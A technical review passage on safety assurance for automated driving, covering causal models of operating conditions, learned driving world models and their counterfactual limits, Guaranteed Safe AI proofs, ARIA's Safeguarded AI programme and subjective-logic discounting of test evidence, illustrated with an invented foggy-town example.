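Koopmann and colleagues use causal models to derive limits for the operational design domain. Their main example is low friction between tyres and road, defined as a friction coefficient μ of 0.4 or less. They measure the danger with the larger of two "threat numbers", one for braking and one for steering. The brake threat number is the deceleration the car needs to avoid a collision, divided by the deceleration it can achieve. If it is above 1, braking alone cannot prevent the collision.

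The braking car shows how friction affects the threat number. At 50 km/h, the car needs to decelerate at 4.2 m/s² when it detects a pedestrian 30 metres away. The ordinary wet road allows 5 m/s², so the threat number is 0.84. If μ is 0.4, the tyres can provide at most about 3.9 m/s², the threat number rises to 1.07, and the car hits the pedestrian.

The analysis then proceeds as follows.

1. Analysts draw a causal graph in which weather, temperature, tyres and vehicle dynamics influence friction, and friction influences the threat number. They also state the context, meaning the road users and conditions that the graph takes for granted. A narrower context makes the graph simpler but less general.
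2. They check the graph against data. The modelled causes should explain when low friction occurs, and low friction should explain a good part of the high threat numbers.
3. They set friction to "low" and "normal" in the model and compare the results. If the effect is small, they drop the subject.
4. They look for causes that somebody can control. A manufacturer cannot control the weather, but it can keep its cars off the road in bad weather.
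5. They turn those causes into a rule and test it by another intervention in the model.

In the example, the car must not operate when precipitation reaches 10 mm per hour and the temperature is at or below 0 °C. This rule illustrates the method but would be a poor limit for a real car, because light freezing rain also leaves ice, and ice stays on the road after the rain has stopped. The test in the last step could expose both problems, but only if the graph includes ice on the road and the data include light freezing rain.

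Koopmann and colleagues contrast such a rule with a general instruction to keep at least five metres from other road users. The instruction would also lower the average threat number, but it would not help a car that skids on an empty icy road, and it would make the car keep a needless distance from parked vehicles. The manufacturer could cite the lower average in a safety case, but could not argue that it had dealt with low friction.

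### Structural Causal World Models

A causal model of friction covers one hazard, whereas the Structural Causal World Models (SCWMs) of Zou and colleagues cover a system's safe operating conditions as a whole. Engineers can read these models, and software can check them. The method is meant for any safety-critical field, but the examples come from automated driving and focus on finding hazards and deriving safety requirements.

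An SCWM combines symbolic constraints, probabilities and causal links, which engineers often keep in separate documents. Symbolic constraints are rules that a situation either satisfies or violates, such as a minimum visibility. Probabilities represent uncertainty about the situation and the system's performance. Causal links connect conditions to their consequences, so that engineers can calculate how a change in one part affects the others. In Zou's view, most current world models in AI learn to predict likely future states but lack symbolic constraints and causal links, and operating assumptions often remain outside the model too.

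The foggy town is simple enough to show how the three could work together. The following calculation illustrates this using the invented figures from the earlier table.

*Hazard.* The analysts search the model for combinations of conditions with a high collision risk. Fast driving in fog stands out, with 40 expected collisions per million encounters. It accounts for only 2% of encounters but 18% of expected collisions.

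*Requirement.* Suppose the manufacturer has set a limit of 4 collisions per million encounters, which the car exceeds at 4.42. If *s* is the share of fog encounters in which the car drives slowly, the overall risk is

0.8 × 3.4 + 0.2 × [5*s* + 40(1 − *s*)] = 10.72 − 7*s*,

where 3.4 is the average risk in clear weather. The limit holds when *s* is at least 0.96. The analysts can pass this requirement down to a component. If the car slows down whenever its visibility sensor reports fog, the sensor has to recognise at least 96% of fog encounters. In a town where 30% of encounters happen in fog, the same calculation would require nearly 99%. An engineer who asks why the sensor needs such a high detection rate can follow the calculation back to the collision limit.

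*Monitor.* While the car is driving, the sensor gives only a probability *q* that there is fog. The expected risk at high speed is then 4(1 − *q*) + 40*q*, or 4 + 36*q*, per million. If the manufacturer permits at most 10 per million in any single encounter, *q* must not exceed one sixth. Software can check this constraint continuously, and the car must slow down when the fog probability is above about 17%.

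Using one model for all these tasks means that the hazard analysis, the requirement and the monitor use the same estimate of how dangerous fog is, but also that an error in the model affects all of them. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) cautiously expect a combination of extensions to conventional practice to "go some way" towards reducing the gaps in assurance for autonomous systems.

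Engineers can also use a causal graph to monitor the assumptions behind it. The procedure in Heyn (2025) derives runtime checks and test criteria from the independences that a graph implies. Suppose the braking car's engineers assume that fog affects the detector only by reducing contrast. Among images with the same contrast, the detector should then miss equally many pedestrians in fog and in clear weather. If it misses more in fog, the graph lacks an arrow for some other effect of fog, perhaps droplets on the lens that distort the image. The engineers would learn of the error without waiting for a collision.

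### What other descriptions of the environment can express

An ODD taxonomy, such as the one in ISO 34503, is one of several existing ways to describe the conditions in which a car drives. Manufacturers can use it to specify fog with a visibility of at least 100 metres, and software can check whether current conditions meet that limit. The taxonomy does not include the probability of fog or its effect on the detector, so manufacturers cannot use it to explain why the limit is 100 metres rather than 150.

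Engineers use domain analysis to examine the driving environment within those limits systematically, so that they are less likely to overlook a situation in which the car needs a particular response. *SOCA* (Butz, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) presents one such framework for highly automated driving. Engineers also need a quantitative model to estimate how often these situations occur, or how a change in the car's behaviour would affect the risk.

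Given that the car is driving slowly in the foggy town, a Bayesian network of context returns a 53% probability of fog and a collision risk of 3.1 per million. The arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network don't have to run from cause to effect. Analysts can draw an arrow from speed to fog and still reproduce every observed frequency, because Bayes' rule works in both directions. Setting the speed in such a network would then wrongly change the probability of fog. Gansch and colleagues therefore distinguish networks with a causal structure, which support interventions, from those without one.

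| Description | What it can express about fog | A question that needs something more |
|---|---|---|
| ODD taxonomy | "Visibility must be at least 100 metres" | How much does the risk rise at 100 metres? |
| Domain analysis | "A pedestrian may step out from behind a parked car in fog" | How often does this happen? |
| Bayesian network of context | "If the car is driving slowly, there is probably fog" | What would happen if the car always drove slowly? |
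| Causal Bayesian network | "Always driving slowly would reduce the risk to 1.8 per million" | Would this particular collision have happened at low speed? |
| Structural causal model | "One in eight of the fast collisions in fog would have happened anyway" | Which conditions may the car drive in? |
| SCWM | All of these, with the operating limits as constraints | Is the model right? |

The approaches in the table can be combined. A manufacturer needs the taxonomy to define the variables of a causal model, and domain analysis can show which variables to include. Causal Bayesian networks can answer some counterfactual questions, such as the one about traffic acting on a single sensor, but others depend on equations that probability tables do not contain. When a limit follows directly from physics or law, a taxonomy entry may be enough for the safety case, and a causal model would add work without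 changing the decision.

### Confidence scores while the car is driving

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) connects several of these descriptions for an automated valet parking system. The driver leaves the car at a drop-off point, and the car drives itself to a parking space. A neural network detects obstacles and triggers the emergency brake.

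The method starts with a graph of the car's abilities, which links "detect obstacle" to weather, illumination, the angle of the sun and the layout of the car park. A hazard analysis and a fault tree then narrow these conditions to measurable attributes. Fog, for example, has five severity classes defined by visibility, and the fourth runs from 60 to 244 metres. The braking car's limit of 100 metres falls inside that class, so its manufacturer would need to divide the class further.

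Next, the fault tree becomes a Bayesian network. Each event becomes a variable and each gate becomes a table of probabilities, which experts fill in at first and which can later be corrected with data. The network also has variables for the completeness of the training data, the adequacy of testing and the detector's own uncertainty. The system measures this uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, running the same image through the detector several times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and recording how much the outputs vary.

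During operation, sensors report the current weather, light and speed, and the network calculates confidence scores for particular items of evidence in the safety case. This is useful because an assessor normally accepts or rejects a test report once, for the whole ODD. In the braking case, a report based mainly on clear-weather images could receive full confidence on a sunny morning but much less in fog.

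The score is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance measure how well the data cover relevant scenarios by dividing the number of times those scenarios appear in the dataset by the total number of samples. A dataset consisting entirely of pedestrians in light fog would get a perfect coverage score, even if it contained no children or dense fog. Counting how many of the required scenarios appear often enough would be a better measure.

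The "causal" part of the method is the analysis that produces the network. At runtime the network only updates its probabilities from sensor readings. This is enough to decide how far to trust the detector in the present weather, but it can give the wrong answer when a monitor has to choose a speed. Suppose a monitor in the foggy town loses its visibility reading while the car is driving fast. If it compares the observed risks of 5.1 per million for fast driving and 3.1 per million for slow driving, it will calculate that slowing down reduces the risk by about 39%. But since the car is driving fast, there is a 97% chance that the weather is clear, and slowing down would actually reduce the risk to 1.1 per million, or by 78%. The error disappears when the visibility reading is available, because the monitor then compares fast and slow driving in the same weather.

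Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine the ODD boundaries automatically, using a decision tree (a set of learned if-then rules) to sort simulated drives into those inside and outside the safe limits. Some of the published rules look odd. When the sun is low, one pair of rules accepts weak vehicle lighting and rejects strong lighting. Another pair, for fast driving in heavier rain, accepts visibility below about 2,600 metres and rejects clearer air, assuming that the fog values are visibilities in metres, as elsewhere in the paper. Better light and clearer air should not make detection harder, unless glare is the reason in the first case. More probably, these conditions happened to coincide with others that caused the failures in the simulated drives, since a decision tree learns such coincidences as readily as causes. Before adopting a learned limit, engineers could use a causal model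 to vary the lighting or visibility and see whether the failures change.

### Changing numbers of road users

All the models so far have a fixed list of variables, but the number of people and vehicles around a car changes constantly. A model of one car and one pedestrian has no variables for a cyclist who rides into view. The graph also grows with the length of the drive, because analysts usually copy every variable for every time step.

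*Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Vehicles to Simplify Temporal System Construction* (Howard and Kunze, 2025) solves the second problem with variables that refer to the previous time step. For instance, the car's current velocity is its velocity one step earlier plus its acceleration multiplied by the length of the step. The same equation applies at every step, so the graph stays the same size however long the drive lasts.

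The model is divided into modules, roughly one for each vehicle, so that road users can come and go. The modules connect through "socket variables". A socket variable takes its value from the output of a connected module, or from a probability distribution when nothing is connected. The software can attach a cyclist module to the car's model when a cyclist appears and detach it when the cyclist has gone. A time-conditional variable switches between two inputs at a set moment, which keeps the cyclist from influencing anything that happened before the cyclist arrived.

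Changing the model during a drive could make it wrong about earlier events. Howard and Kunze prove that modules can be added and removed so that the latest version still describes all previous time steps correctly, a property they call retrospective causal stationarity. The guarantee does not cover future time steps, because another road user may appear at any moment.

Howard and Kunze demonstrate the method on a crash built from recorded traffic on German motorways. One car merges into a lane after a second car has begun to brake, and they collide. Howard and Kunze rerun the scene with each driver's action changed in turn. There is no crash if the first car doesn't merge, but if the second car doesn't brake, it hits a different vehicle. They conclude that, as far as the drivers' decisions go, the merging driver appears to be more to blame.

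This reasoning uses the legal "but-for" test, under which an action caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The test works well when every cause was necessary, but fails when either of two causes would have been enough. If the braking car's detector misses a pedestrian and its brakes have also failed, repairing only one fault would not have prevented the collision, so neither would count as a cause. Howard and Kunze acknowledge that they use the simple form of the test, without the refinements that philosophers have developed for such cases.

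The demonstration covers a single crash, which Howard and Kunze created by altering one vehicle's recorded behaviour. Their architecture is intended mainly for analysis after the event. A manufacturer could use it to investigate near misses and decide which ones point to a weakness in the car. To support a claim about future traffic, the architecture would also need to model how often new road users appear and how they behave.

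## What causal and learned world models cannot establish

Every conclusion drawn from a causal model depends on the model's assumptions. In the foggy town, the analysts calculated that a car that always drove fast would have 11.2 collisions per million encounters. That figure is correct if weather, speed and outcome depend on one another as the model's equations state. The calculation cannot test that assumption, and the driving records often cannot confirm it either, because quite different models can fit the same records.

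### Fog that nobody recorded

Suppose the car has no visibility sensor and nobody matches its logs to weather reports. The logs still show 5.1 collisions per million fast encounters and 3.1 per million slow ones. But the analysts can no longer compare fast and slow driving in the same weather, which they would need to do to find the effect of speed. A better statistical method would not help, because several towns where speed has different effects would produce exactly these logs.

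| What the logs leave out | Collisions per million if the car always drove slowly | Collisions per million if it always drove fast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, which slows the car and makes collisions more likely (the true case) | 1.8 | 11.2 | 6.2 |
| Nothing that affects both speed and collisions | 3.1 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Raised crossings, which slow the car and make collisions less likely | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 |

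In the last town, a fifth of encounters happen on streets with raised crossings. The car drives slowly in 90% of those encounters and in 20% of the others. Speed doesn't affect the collision risk, which is 1.26 per million on the streets with raised crossings and 5.21 per million elsewhere. Slow driving looks safer only because more than half of it happens on the safer streets. Making the car always drive slowly would prevent no collisions there, whereas in the foggy town it would prevent 59% of them.

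More driving would only make the 5.1 and 3.1 figures more precise. If the analysts assume nothing about what the logs leave out, they can conclude only that the risk of always driving fast lies between 3.4 per million and 34%. The upper figure is the risk if every slow encounter would have ended in a collision at high speed. This is absurd, but the analysts need knowledge from outside the logs to rule it out.

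### Missing variables, reversed arrows and changed conditions

A model can also omit a variable without distorting any average. Suppose 5% of encounters happen on steep streets, and steepness affects neither the fog nor the car's choice of speed. In fog, a slow car has 62 collisions per million encounters on steep streets and 2 per million elsewhere. The average is 5, as in the model, and the estimated effect of speed is also correct. But the monitor from the previous section, which permits a risk of at most 10 per million in any single encounter, would let the car drive slowly down a steep street in fog, where the risk is just over six times that limit.

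A causal model can fit the data perfectly and still have an arrow pointing the wrong way. Suppose a log covers 1,000 encounters. The detector reported low confidence in 100 of them, and the car braked hard in 80 of those and in 20 of the other 900. Low confidence may make the driving software brake hard, or hard braking may tip the camera forward and so lower the detector's confidence. Both models reproduce the counts. Eliminating low confidence would reduce hard braking from 10% of encounters to 2.2% under the first model, but would not reduce it under the second. Precise timestamps could distinguish the two models, but not if the log stores only one summary per encounter.

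Causal models are easy to update for some changes in conditions. If fog becomes more common, the analysts change one number and keep the rest. Updating is harder when a mechanism changes, for instance because engineers retrain the detector or people react to the cars. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around automated vehicles as they get used to them. Pedestrians might adapt too. If they learned that the car always drives slowly and stepped out twice as often, collisions per kilometre would fall by 19% instead of 59%, even though the model's risk per encounter was still correct.

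### Checks that can refute a causal model

Engineers can refute a causal model by testing its predictions, but a pass does not rule out other models that make the same predictions. Suppose that, in a causal graph, fog makes a detector miss pedestrians only by lowering image contrast. Among images with equal contrast, the miss rate should then be the same in fog and in clear weather. A clear difference would refute the graph. Equal rates are compatible with it, but also with the reverse chain, in which missed pedestrians lower the contrast and low contrast causes fog. Engineers reject the reverse chain because they know how fog works, not because of the test.

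The model of the foggy town cannot fail a test of this kind, because it has an arrow between every pair of variables and so implies no independences. Its crucial assumption is that nothing besides the weather affects both speed and collisions, and data on weather, speed and collisions alone cannot show that this is false.

Experiments are more powerful. Setting the speed at random would distinguish the three towns in the table, because the ratio of high-speed to low-speed collisions would differ between them. Even if such an experiment were ethical, half a million encounters at each speed would produce too few collisions for a clear result. There would be about six at high speed and one at low speed in the foggy town, and about two at each speed in the town with raised crossings. Engineers could instead count near misses or stage encounters with a dummy, if they can justify assuming that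 speed affects these events as it affects real collisions. Even then, an experiment on speed would not test the rest of the graph.

A sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. If a hidden condition is *a* times as common in fast encounters as in slow ones, and multiplies the collision risk by *b*, it can produce a spurious risk ratio of at most

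*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1).

In the town with raised crossings, streets without them account for 97% of fast encounters and 47% of slow ones, so *a* is 2.06. These streets are 4.14 times as dangerous as those with raised crossings, so *b* is 4.14. The formula gives 1.64, just enough to explain the observed ratio of 1.63. If *a* and *b* were equal, 2.65 each would be enough. Hidden causes can also mask an effect, as in the foggy town. Engineers can use this analysis to work out how strong a hidden cause would have to be, but they still have to judge whether one exists.

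### Why learned world models have the same problem

A learned world model is a neural network trained to predict how an environment will evolve, often using the system's actions as input. World models for driving typically take a camera image and a planned trajectory and generate a video of the next few seconds. A car can use such a model to compare manoeuvres before choosing one, and a manufacturer can use it as a simulator.

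Training teaches the network what usually followed an action in the recorded data. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that this equals the effect of *setting* the action only if the driver's choice carried no information about the world beyond what the network receives. A driver who slows down after hearing a child's voice breaks this condition if the network receives only images. In the foggy town, a network that could not observe the weather would predict 5.1 collisions per million for fast driving instead of 11.2. If the network could see the fog clearly, it would not make this error. But *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that logs contain outcomes only for the actions drivers took. Claims about other actions therefore need explicit causal assumptions,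 supported where possible by experiments or interactive simulation.

Zou similarly argues that a predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but assessors often need to know what happens when visibility itself deteriorates. In the foggy town, the observed risk is 8.5 per million in fog and 3.4 in clear weather, a ratio of 2.5. That ratio describes a car that usually slows down in fog. If fog closes in and the visibility sensor fails to report it, a fast car keeps its speed and its risk rises tenfold, from 4 to 40 per million. Zou still does not consider work on prediction misguided, and expects future systems to depend on it.

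### What calibration cannot repair

A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 1% probability happen 1% of the time. Better calibration corrects probabilities that are too high or too low, but it does not make the model distinguish cases it treats as the same. The model that ignores steep streets is already perfectly calibrated, since a slow car in fog does have five collisions per million encounters overall. Recalibrating it would not reveal the risk of 62 per million on steep streets.

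Ma and colleagues apply this argument to hazards that a learned model has never represented. The network compresses each scene into an internal state, and if that state omits the gap between two parked vans, no risk score computed from it can account for a child who might run out between them. Ma and colleagues want world models to flag which of their premises lack support, so that the car can slow down, look again or wait. Their proposal is conceptual, with no experiments, and they do not explain how a network would flag a premise that it does not represent.

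The training objective helps determine what a world model's internal state omits. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 163 works, distinguishes information sufficient for a task from information sufficient for safety. Two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact the system needs to choose a safe action. According to the survey, models trained only to predict reward may leave out hazards, realistic video can hide errors in cause and physics, and models built around objects may miss rare ones. When one network both chooses actions and evaluates them, shared data and representations can cause the same error in the choice and the evaluation.

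Planning can make small model errors worse, because a planner searches for actions that the model rates highly. Suppose a car's world model wrongly passes 1% of dangerous manoeuvres as safe, and the planner considers 100 dangerous manoeuvres. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that the model passes at least one, and a planner optimising for speed may well select it. A model's average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the manoeuvres the car will perform.

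### Tests on collisions and on actions not taken

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving* describes a driving-simulator benchmark that measures safety judgements directly. The benchmark takes a recorded situation and computes the short-term outcome of each path and speed the planner could have chosen. A model trained only on positive examples could have a very low error on held-out data and still often rate dangerous actions as safe. Adding explicit risk variables and rules to the training substantially reduced these false passes.

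*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests whether models can predict an imminent crash. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison took 100 real recordings in which the car with the camera crashed, and gave each model one frame and the car's recorded trajectory. When the frame came from half a second before impact, two published models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9% and 12% of cases. In many of the other videos, the car departed from its given trajectory or the vehicle ahead kept exactly the same speed. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished. The researchers attribute this to survivorship bias in the training data, where almost every dangerous situation ends safely.

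Their own model, trained on accident videos as well as ordinary driving, generated the collision in 86% of cases. The test videos came from the same collection as its accident training videos, which probably gave it some advantage. It also produced false collisions in 8% of uneventful clips from that collection, compared with 2% for the other two models. On a standard set of ordinary drives, no model exceeded 1%. If a model were used as an alarm, even a 1% rate would mean that only about one alarm in 120 was genuine, assuming one scene in 10,000 led to a collision. A warning half a second before impact would also come too late for the braking car, which travels seven metres in that time before its brakes act. The test is useful mainly because it is easy and two of the three models still failed it.

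The same researchers tested whether better predictions improve the choice of action. They drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy and used the models to choose between braking and continuing. While the dummy was crossing, the retrained model led to braking at all 30 decision points and Vista at nine. Before the crossing, the retrained model led to unnecessary braking at three of 30 points and Vista at none. The decision points come from six trials, so they are far from independent, but the difference during the crossing is large.

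Zhang and colleagues asked what the camera would have recorded in the same episode if the car had braked or accelerated, which matters for accident investigation. In a simulator, they could replay the scene with a different action and compare the result with a model's video. Their 186 cases include scenes in which a vehicle emerges from a side street. A score of 0 means that the video resembles a replay without the event, and 1 means that it matches the replay with the event.

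| World model | Given only the history and the new action | Also given the rest of the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 0.33 to 0.38 | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| DrivingWorld | 0.24 to 0.31 | 0.64 to 0.67 |

The ranges come from two ways of comparing images. The earlier frames often gave no sign that a vehicle would emerge, so the low scores in the middle column do not show that the models predict badly. A counterfactual answer has to use what actually happened to infer the state of the world, then change the action, then predict. Zhang and colleagues did this by transferring visible parts of the later frames to the new camera position. Their method works only for about a second after the action changes, because it assumes that other road users do not react. Assessors can still use the result by asking, for any reconstructed accident, whether the model received the whole recording or only the part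 before the event.

### Proofs relative to a model

Guaranteed Safe AI is the most ambitious programme for using world models in safety arguments. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by 17 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI systems. It proposes combining the world model, safety specification and verifier introduced earlier. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs. The verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, that others can check. This approach can treat the AI system as a black box.

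Suppose the specification for the braking car is that it stops within 30 metres of a detection. In the world model, speed is at most 50 km/h, the delay is at most half a second and deceleration is between 4.2 and 8 m/s². In the worst case, the car travels about 7 metres during the delay and 23 metres while braking, which is just within the limit. The proof covers every combination of values in these ranges, including those that nobody has tested, but it does not show that conditions on real roads stay within them.

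Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation if it includes everything the world can do, even if it also includes things that never happen. If the model had to include ice on which the car can brake at only 1 m/s², the manufacturer would have to limit the car to 26 km/h, unless it could detect the ice. Human behaviour is even harder to include. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests specifying a set of possible human behaviours and proving the system safe for each one. If the set lets a pedestrian step out at any distance from the car, no moving car can satisfy a rule never to hit anybody. The manufacturer would have to weaken the rule or exclude some behaviour from the set. Excluding it would mean assuming that it won't happen, which is an assumption like the one about parked cars at the start of the braking case.

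The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Black-box simulators, such as the video models above, are at level 1. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws are at level 4. At level 5, engineers need no world model because they prove that the specification holds in all possible worlds. Engineers can mix levels, for example by using a stronger model for the sensors than for the people.

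### Who validates the model?

Critics object that this only moves the problem from the AI system to the world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the programme, quotes Andrew Dickson's argument that any proof will concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance mission to Mars, where the guarantee covered the lander's software but not the landing.

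Defenders of this approach accept that the guarantees concern a model, but reply that the model need not be exact. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without giving the exact temperature. Software can also compare the model with incoming observations and switch to a simpler backup controller when the two don't match. Finally, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and with this one they are at least written down.

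*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also shows how to include doubt about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The braking car processes 20 images a second, or 72,000 an hour. If each image is a step and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety over an hour of driving is only 93%.

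Aviation has a much stricter standard: catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems must be rarer than about 10⁻⁹ per hour (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*). To match that, ε would have to be about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Engineers who only watched for errors in the model would need 3 billion error-free hours to establish this with 95% confidence, the same number as if they tested the car directly. The proof therefore saves testing only if confidence in the model has another source, such as well-understood physics. Using one model for many vehicles would also help, because the work of validating it would be spread across them.

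In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be both feasible and informative. This objection is much stronger for open streets than for machinery. Another commenter asks how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and nobody has a convincing method yet. The first critic also argues that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That objection is weak, because monitoring checks the condition on which the guarantee depends.

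A related proposal, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), would have agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic one that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error that the simplification introduced. Measuring this error would partly test the assumption that the model is accurate, although an error measured on summer roads may be larger in winter.

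### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The main public investment in this approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA planned to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI agents, but the programme has since changed direction.

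In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. David Dalrymple, the programme's founding director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann has since succeeded him, and the programme's revised thesis appeared in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

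The first applications will be in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. A call for verified security components and attacks on them was open until 1 July 2026. ARIA's existing cyber-physical projects continue, and Ammann hopes to return to such systems as the tools mature.

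Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because engineers designed the processors and programs that they have to model. An earlier American programme also showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even on a crewed helicopter. But success in cybersecurity would mainly show that AI can reduce the work needed to produce proofs, not that anyone can validate a model of a foggy street. Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier, and wants better tools for people to audit them.

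### What Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to understand

Bloomfield and Rushby's "dependability perspective" starts from the methods that made aircraft and nuclear systems safe. To assure a critical system, developers and assessors need a near-complete understanding of how it works and what its hazards are. They must also know how the design removes or reduces each hazard, and have good reason to be sure that engineers have implemented the design correctly. Developers and assessors do not have this knowledge of large neural networks.

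They also distinguish verification from validation, which are easy to confuse when a system comes with a proof. Verification checks that a design meets its specification and can, in principle, be perfectly accurate. Validation checks that the requirements would make the system safe in its real environment, and it depends on assumptions that are often the most error-prone part of the project. Guaranteed Safe AI automates verification, but most doubts about world models concern validation.

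An automated car's perception system builds its model of the road. Conventional software can check each planned action against that model, but if the model omits a pedestrian who is on the road, the check will pass even when the action would hit that person. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) therefore recommends adding a simple guard with its own sensor and a model that engineers can fully understand. The paper's example is automatic emergency braking with radar, assured for a very narrow operational design domain such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

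Such a guard may brake harshly or unnecessarily, and could cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest placing another learned system between it and the main one. If the main system classifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the intermediate system might change lanes as a precaution, before the guard has to brake. The intermediate system only has to reduce the number of emergencies, so its developers need less evidence for it than if safety depended on it alone.

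A radar guard on the braking car would support a narrower claim than the manufacturer wants, perhaps that the car brakes for any large object directly ahead. That claim might not cover a pedestrian who steps out from the side. But for the cases it does cover, an assessor could check the sensor, the braking calculation and the stated conditions without trusting the neural network.

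## Combining several artefacts into one judgement

The manufacturer of the braking car may now have a recall test, an audit of the labels, a set of simulation results and a radar guard, and it must consider them together to decide whether to sell the car. Assessors usually combine such evidence by discussing it, but they can do part of this by calculation, in three main ways.

| Method | Inputs | Operation | Output | Weak point |
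|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | A test result and evidence about its quality | Trust the result less, in proportion to the doubts about its quality | A lower estimate with a wider range | Somebody has to put a number on each doubt |
| Propagation through a system model | Failure probabilities of components and a model of how they interact | Calculate how often the whole system fails | A failure probability for the system | The components may depend on one another in ways the model omits |
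| Parallel lines of argument | Two or more arguments for the same claim | Ask how often all of them would support the claim if it were false | Stronger belief in the claim | The arguments may share an assumption |

### Discounting a test result

*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) presents a method for judging how confident we can be, given quantitative evidence, that a learned component meets a safety requirement. Suppose the component passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a recall of 99.5% against a target of 98%. A check of 1,000 labels finds 997 correct. The data supplier puts the data's representativeness at 99.5%, but nobody has verified that figure.

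The method uses subjective logic, a way of calculating with uncertain beliefs that Audun Jøsang developed. An opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, give the formulas for turning *r* successes and *s* failures into an opinion:

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

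uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The 2 stops a small sample from producing certainty. One success and no failures, for example, give a belief of only one third. To get a single estimate, the analyst multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate, normally 0.5, and adds the result to the belief.

The supplier's figure comes without counts, so the analyst has to choose an opinion for it. For example, a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01 give an estimate of 99.5%.

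The discounting operator then combines two opinions. It multiplies the belief and the disbelief in the recall by the belief in the data, and assigns the rest to uncertainty.

| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall test | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% |
| Label check | 0.9950 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 | 99.60% |
| Supplier's figure | 0.9900 | 0 | 0.0100 | 99.50% |
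| Recall, discounted for the labels | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% |
| Recall, discounted for both | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% |

Simply multiplying the three percentages gives 98.7%, so the extra machinery seems to achieve very little. But the two calculations treat bad data differently. The plain product counts every untrustworthy test as a failure. Discounting amounts to

new estimate = trust × old estimate + (1 − trust) × 0.5,

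where trust is the belief in the data. In other words, it assumes a recall of 50% wherever the data cannot be trusted. The results are close only because the analyst entered the supplier's 99.5% as a belief of 0.99. With a base rate of 0 the final estimate would be 98.0%, and with a base rate of 1 it would be 99.5%.

More usefully, subjective logic also gives a range for the recall. Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each value of the recall is. An uncertainty of 0.0150 corresponds to a sample of only about 131 tests, although the engineers ran 40,000. The 95% interval for the adjusted recall therefore starts at about 96.3%, well below the target.

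Further testing would hardly change this, because almost all the uncertainty now comes from the labels and the supplier. If the manufacturer removed all doubt about representativeness, the lower bound would rise to about 98.2% and the component would meet its target. A project manager can use this result to decide what to check next, even without trusting the exact percentages.

These figures warrant caution because the input with the least evidence behind it has the most influence on them. An assessor who thought an unverified figure deserved a belief of 0.9 would get an adjusted recall of 94.3%, with a lower bound of about 81%. Herd and Burton found the same sensitivity when they trained a network on German traffic signs. It recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%, but they recommend assuming at most 94% after allowing for the sample size and the model's calibration. When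 they also discounted for how much of the operating domain the data covered, the lower bound fell to 91% at a coverage of 99%, and to 70% at a coverage of 90%. They acknowledge that researchers still have to test how well these ranges match the actual statistical uncertainty.

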